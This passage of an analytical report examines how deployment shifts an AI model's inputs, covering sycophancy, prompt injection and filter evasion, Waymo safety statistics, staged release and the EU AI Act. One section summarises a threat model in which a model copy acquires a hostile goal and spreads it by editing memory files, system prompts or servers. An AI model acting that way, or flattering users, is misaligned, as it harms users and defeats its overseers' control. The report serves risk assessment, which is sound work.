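OpenAI concluded that problems of personality and honesty should be able to stop a launch even when the metrics are good, and it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases. It also said that it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had a year earlier. Sycophancy does more damage in those conversations than in requests for computer code, so the change in use had increased the harm from a fault that the tests didn't cover.

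### How release changes the inputs

People choose what to send a model partly based on how it responds, so the deployment distribution D, which this report has so far treated as independent of the model, depends on the weights θ. The risk after release is therefore R(θ, D(θ)). A developer can't sample D(θ) before release because it doesn't exist yet.

Attackers change a model's inputs on purpose. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists a report from February 10, 2023, three days after the chatbot's launch, that a prompt injection had made it reveal its secrets. In a prompt injection, text in the input overrides the developer's instructions. If one attack in a million works on a model, and 1,000 people each try 100 a day, they will need about ten days to find one that works. If they post it online, thousands of people may then send it, so a test that measured the success rate of a typical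 attack would be of little use for predicting how often attacks succeed the following week.

Ordinary users adapt as well. They learn which requests work and make more of them, and they may stop checking answers once enough have been right. Their reactions can also change the model through training. OpenAI trained its sycophantic update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thinks probably pushed the model towards agreeing with people.

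A model's own outputs also come back as inputs, even within a single conversation. Microsoft thought Bing's tendency to copy the user's tone was one reason long chats went wrong. Suppose each step of a task has a 1% chance of taking the model into a situation unlike any in its tests. The chance of this happening at least once is about 5% in a five-step task and 39% in a 50-step task. After that, the outcome depends on how the model behaves in situations nobody tested.

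A model's outputs can also return to it as inputs through saved memories or the web. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Willison's list includes a report that Bing behaved very strangely when a user gave it a news article about the earlier attack on it. Testers could not have used that article before the launch, because the launch led to it.

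### Misalignment that spreads during use

*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a 2026 essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how this kind of feedback could affect a model's goals. Companies usually assess a model's alignment before they deploy it. Redwood argues that a mostly benign model might still adopt a dangerous long-term goal in rare circumstances that arise only in real use, such as a very ambitious task with a lot of computing power available. The affected copy could then pass the goal on to other copies, for example by leaving text in a shared codebase, editing memory files or system prompts, or tampering with the servers that run the model.

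This would be hard to test for. Suppose 1 task in a million goes wrong in this way, and each affected copy affects r others on average. If r is 0.5, the total comes to 2 in a million. If r is 2, the number of newly affected copies doubles every round and is about a million times larger after 20 rounds. Tests that run each task separately could in principle measure the 1 in a million, but not r.

Redwood thinks this could happen in less capable models than planned deception would require, because a model that acquires a goal after release doesn't have to hide it throughout training and testing. The essay calls this the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile behaviour, but "still quite unlikely right now", because current models are unreliable, bad at avoiding notice and poor at long-term planning.

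There is little evidence so far. Redwood's main example is Grok's "MechaHitler" posts, but xAI blamed the system prompt, and nothing suggests that Grok was trying to spread anything. The argument is stronger as a criticism of how companies report risk. Of the reports that Redwood reviewed, only Anthropic's on Claude Mythos discussed the possibility. Redwood also expects the argument that earlier models never did this to become less reassuring with each release, because greater capability would make such spreading possible.

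### Driverless cars and their stated conditions

Engineers of driverless cars rely heavily on restricting use. They define an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a car is meant to drive itself and its makers claim it is safe. These conditions can include areas, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they need no human supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would need no supervision under any conditions, but no such car exists, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

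In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the RAND Corporation how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car does at least as well takes

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

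Waymo has now driven almost the distance in that calculation, but it did so by carrying passengers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure works out at about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. These are the rates for crashes with any injury, per million miles:

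| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

This is strong evidence for these five areas. The human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a comparison with a national average would mislead. Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion about the death rate. Even if none had occurred, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of what RAND's calculation requires.

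IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller but still large advantage. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco, so the choice of which crashes to count makes a big difference.

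Waymo's figures also cover a limited set of conditions. The human rates come from surface streets, not freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. In an earlier version of its data page, Waymo says that its operating cities had no significant snow and that it couldn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

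*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas, including Denver, by September 1, 2026. Denver gets plenty of snow, but the published record contains no Denver winter, so the 271.3 million miles driven elsewhere don't establish the crash rate in snow. This is very close to Srivastava's example of a car that hardly ever met snow in its tests. The cars aren't necessarily unsafe in Denver. Waymo (2026) says that its system goes through a formal safety review before deployment, and the company can suspend the service in a storm.

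### A domain for a general-purpose assistant

A car's domain is useful because someone can check whether the car is within it. The car can measure its position, and the operator can look up the weather and refuse a trip. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified were even easier to check, because they had five inputs whose limits can be written on one line.

Nobody has an equivalent for a general-purpose assistant. Microsoft stated the intended uses of Bing, which included refining research through chat and sparking creativity. Roose's conversation about existential questions arguably fits both. A narrower list would have excluded much of what people wanted from the product, and they could still have typed those requests. There is also no natural unit like the mile, and for most requests there is no record of how often a human adviser would have done harm.

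Software can enforce some limits on how a model is used, such as capping the length of a conversation, accepting only certain types of file, or restricting access to verified accounts. It can also limit what the model can do. An assistant with no email tool can't send an email, and this holds for every input, even though nobody can list them all. But leaving out a tool makes the assistant less useful, and doesn't prevent harm from the text it writes.

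Limits on subject matter are harder to enforce because they depend on meaning. A bank can limit its assistant to questions about accounts, but some program has to decide whether a message about a dead relative's debts counts. Even if it always decided correctly, it wouldn't help with phishing, where the harmful request is identical to a permitted one.

### What gets past a filter

An input filter is a program that examines each input and decides whether the model should respond. Bing's filters could hide a response, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Let u be the share of inputs outside the domain, m the fraction of those that the filter misses, and a the fraction of legitimate inputs that it blocks by mistake. Among the inputs that get through, the share from outside the domain is

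s = um / (um + (1 − u)(1 − a))

Suppose that a product receives a million inputs a day, 2% of them from outside the domain, and that its filter misses 5% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Then 1,000 of the 20,000 outside inputs reach the model every day, and 9,800 legitimate requests don't. The share s is about 0.1%. If nobody knows how the model behaves outside its domain, the most anyone can say is that the failure rate on accepted inputs is at most

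(1 − s) × R_in + s

where R_in is the rate on accepted inputs inside the domain. So the filter reduces the untested part of the bound from 2% to 0.1%. That is a big improvement, but it is still 1,000 times too high for a developer who wants to guarantee 1 failure in a million. For that, the filter could miss only about 1 outside input in 20,000. Demonstrating such a low miss rate would take about 60,000 outside inputs with no misses, all drawn from the same distribution as the ones users will send.

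The inputs that a filter misses may also be unusually dangerous. If the model fails on 10% of the 20,000 outside inputs and the filter's misses are random, the model would fail on about 100 of the 1,000 that get through. But it could fail on all 1,000 if whatever gets an input past the filter also makes the model fail. Attackers make this more likely. If a filter misses 5% of outside inputs and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 wordings of a request has about an even chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse it. So if a jailbreak that defeats the filter has been published, the domain is not closed.

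A filter also needs a safe response to a blocked input. Refusing is usually safe for a chatbot, though it can harm a person who urgently needs medical information. For an agent that has already moved half the files in a folder, stopping may be worse than finishing.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the ones the model learned from, whereas a filter flags inputs that its designers chose to exclude. The detector might flag an image when the model's confidence is low, or when the model's internal representation of the image is far from that of every training example. Developers usually use these detectors to block inputs or ask for human help.

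Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use them to estimate accuracy during deployment, without anyone having to label the new images. Their method first counts how often the detector flags an input and corrects the count for misses and false alarms, with the same formula that Srivastava applies to probes. This gives p, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. The estimate is then

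accuracy = (1 − p) × A_in + p × A_out

where A_in and A_out are the model's accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, measured beforehand.

One of their models identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras. It was right 87% of the time on familiar images and 31% of the time on images from unfamiliar cameras. Suppose that a detector catches 80% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. If it flags 31% of a week's photographs, then p, the share that are unfamiliar, is (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 30%. The model's estimated accuracy for that week is 70%, whereas a test on familiar images would still give 87%.

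On five sets of images, the estimates were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the truth. When unfamiliar images were common, the method often did at least ten times better than assuming that the test accuracy still held, but it usually did no better when they were rare. A weak detector also makes the estimates less reliable. On one set, the best detector averaged 61% accuracy across familiar and unfamiliar images, where guessing would give 50%. At that accuracy, the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate of flags by about 4.5.

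The researchers also assigned costs to outcomes in a medical example, where a model looks for growths called polyps in images of the bowel. A correct detection cost $635 per patient and a missed polyp $6,735, while having a clinician check every case cost about $1,925. Without a detector, using the model became more expensive than checking everything by hand once about 40% of inputs were unfamiliar. With a detector that called in the clinician, that threshold rose to about 90%. The dollar figures are illustrative, but a hospital would need this kind of calculation, which includes the fallback as well as the model.

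The method's main weakness is A_out, because inputs can be unfamiliar in many ways. The polyp model was right on 90% of familiar images, but on 71%, 74% and 33% of the images in three unfamiliar collections. Suppose a hospital measured A_out on the first two collections and knew that half of its real images would be unfamiliar. If those images resembled the third collection, the hospital would expect about 81% accuracy but get about 62%.

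Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest using a chatbot's safety filters as detectors, but they haven't tried the method on language models. Most of their experiments used batches in which either every image was familiar or none was. That suits a camera in a new location better than a chatbot, whose successive messages come from different people. An estimate that is off by even 1 percentage point would be useless for failures that occur once in 100,000 responses. The method could help a developer notice that a product has become much less accurate, but it can't certify that a rare harm is still rare.

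### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, developers accept that some inputs will be new and limit how many the model receives before someone checks the results. Microsoft let people into Bing from a waiting list. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. Each stage gives developers a sample of real inputs that no test could have supplied, including people's reactions to the model.

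Suppose a developer gives a new model to 1% of users of a product that receives a million inputs a day. The model will receive 70,000 inputs in a week. If none of them leads to a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1 in 23,000, which could still mean up to 43 failures a day after full release. Littlewood and Strigini's formula also shows the risk of growing too fast, since after n inputs without a failure, the chance that the next 10n will also be free of failures is only 1 in 11.

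These figures assume that the early users resemble the later ones and that somebody notices the failures. People who join a waiting list are probably more curious about the technology than most, and a serious attacker might wait for the full release. GPT-4o's A/B test was a staged release, and it didn't prevent the wider launch because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. A week-long trial also wouldn't reveal harms that build up over months.

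Releasing a model in stages is only useful if the developer can reverse a stage. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't reverse the release, because other people keep their copies.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires something like an operational design domain for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. The provider has to specify an "intended purpose", including the context and conditions of use. Promotional material counts as well as the instructions, so a company can't claim a narrower domain than it advertises. The provider then has to assess the risks of the intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that may result from people's predictable behaviour or interaction with other systems.

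The second phrase matters more for language models. It stops a provider from treating every unplanned input as the user's fault, but it doesn't specify how much a provider should foresee. Someone applying the same standard to Bing could reasonably say that long, personal conversations were foreseeable for a product that invited people to chat. A provider could also foresee that users would write jailbreaks, though nobody could have foreseen the particular ones they would write.

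The Act treats general-purpose models separately because they have no single intended purpose. Their developers have to document the tasks a model is meant for and give information to companies that build on it. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, also have to test them with adversarial inputs, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a failure rate under a stated input distribution.

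The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and its timetable allows the European Commission to fine developers for breaking them from August 2, 2026. The Act originally set the same 2026 date for most of its high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Whichever date applies, a company that adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties for that use. The detailed assessment therefore falls to the company that knows most about the inputs, but that company often can't inspect the weights.
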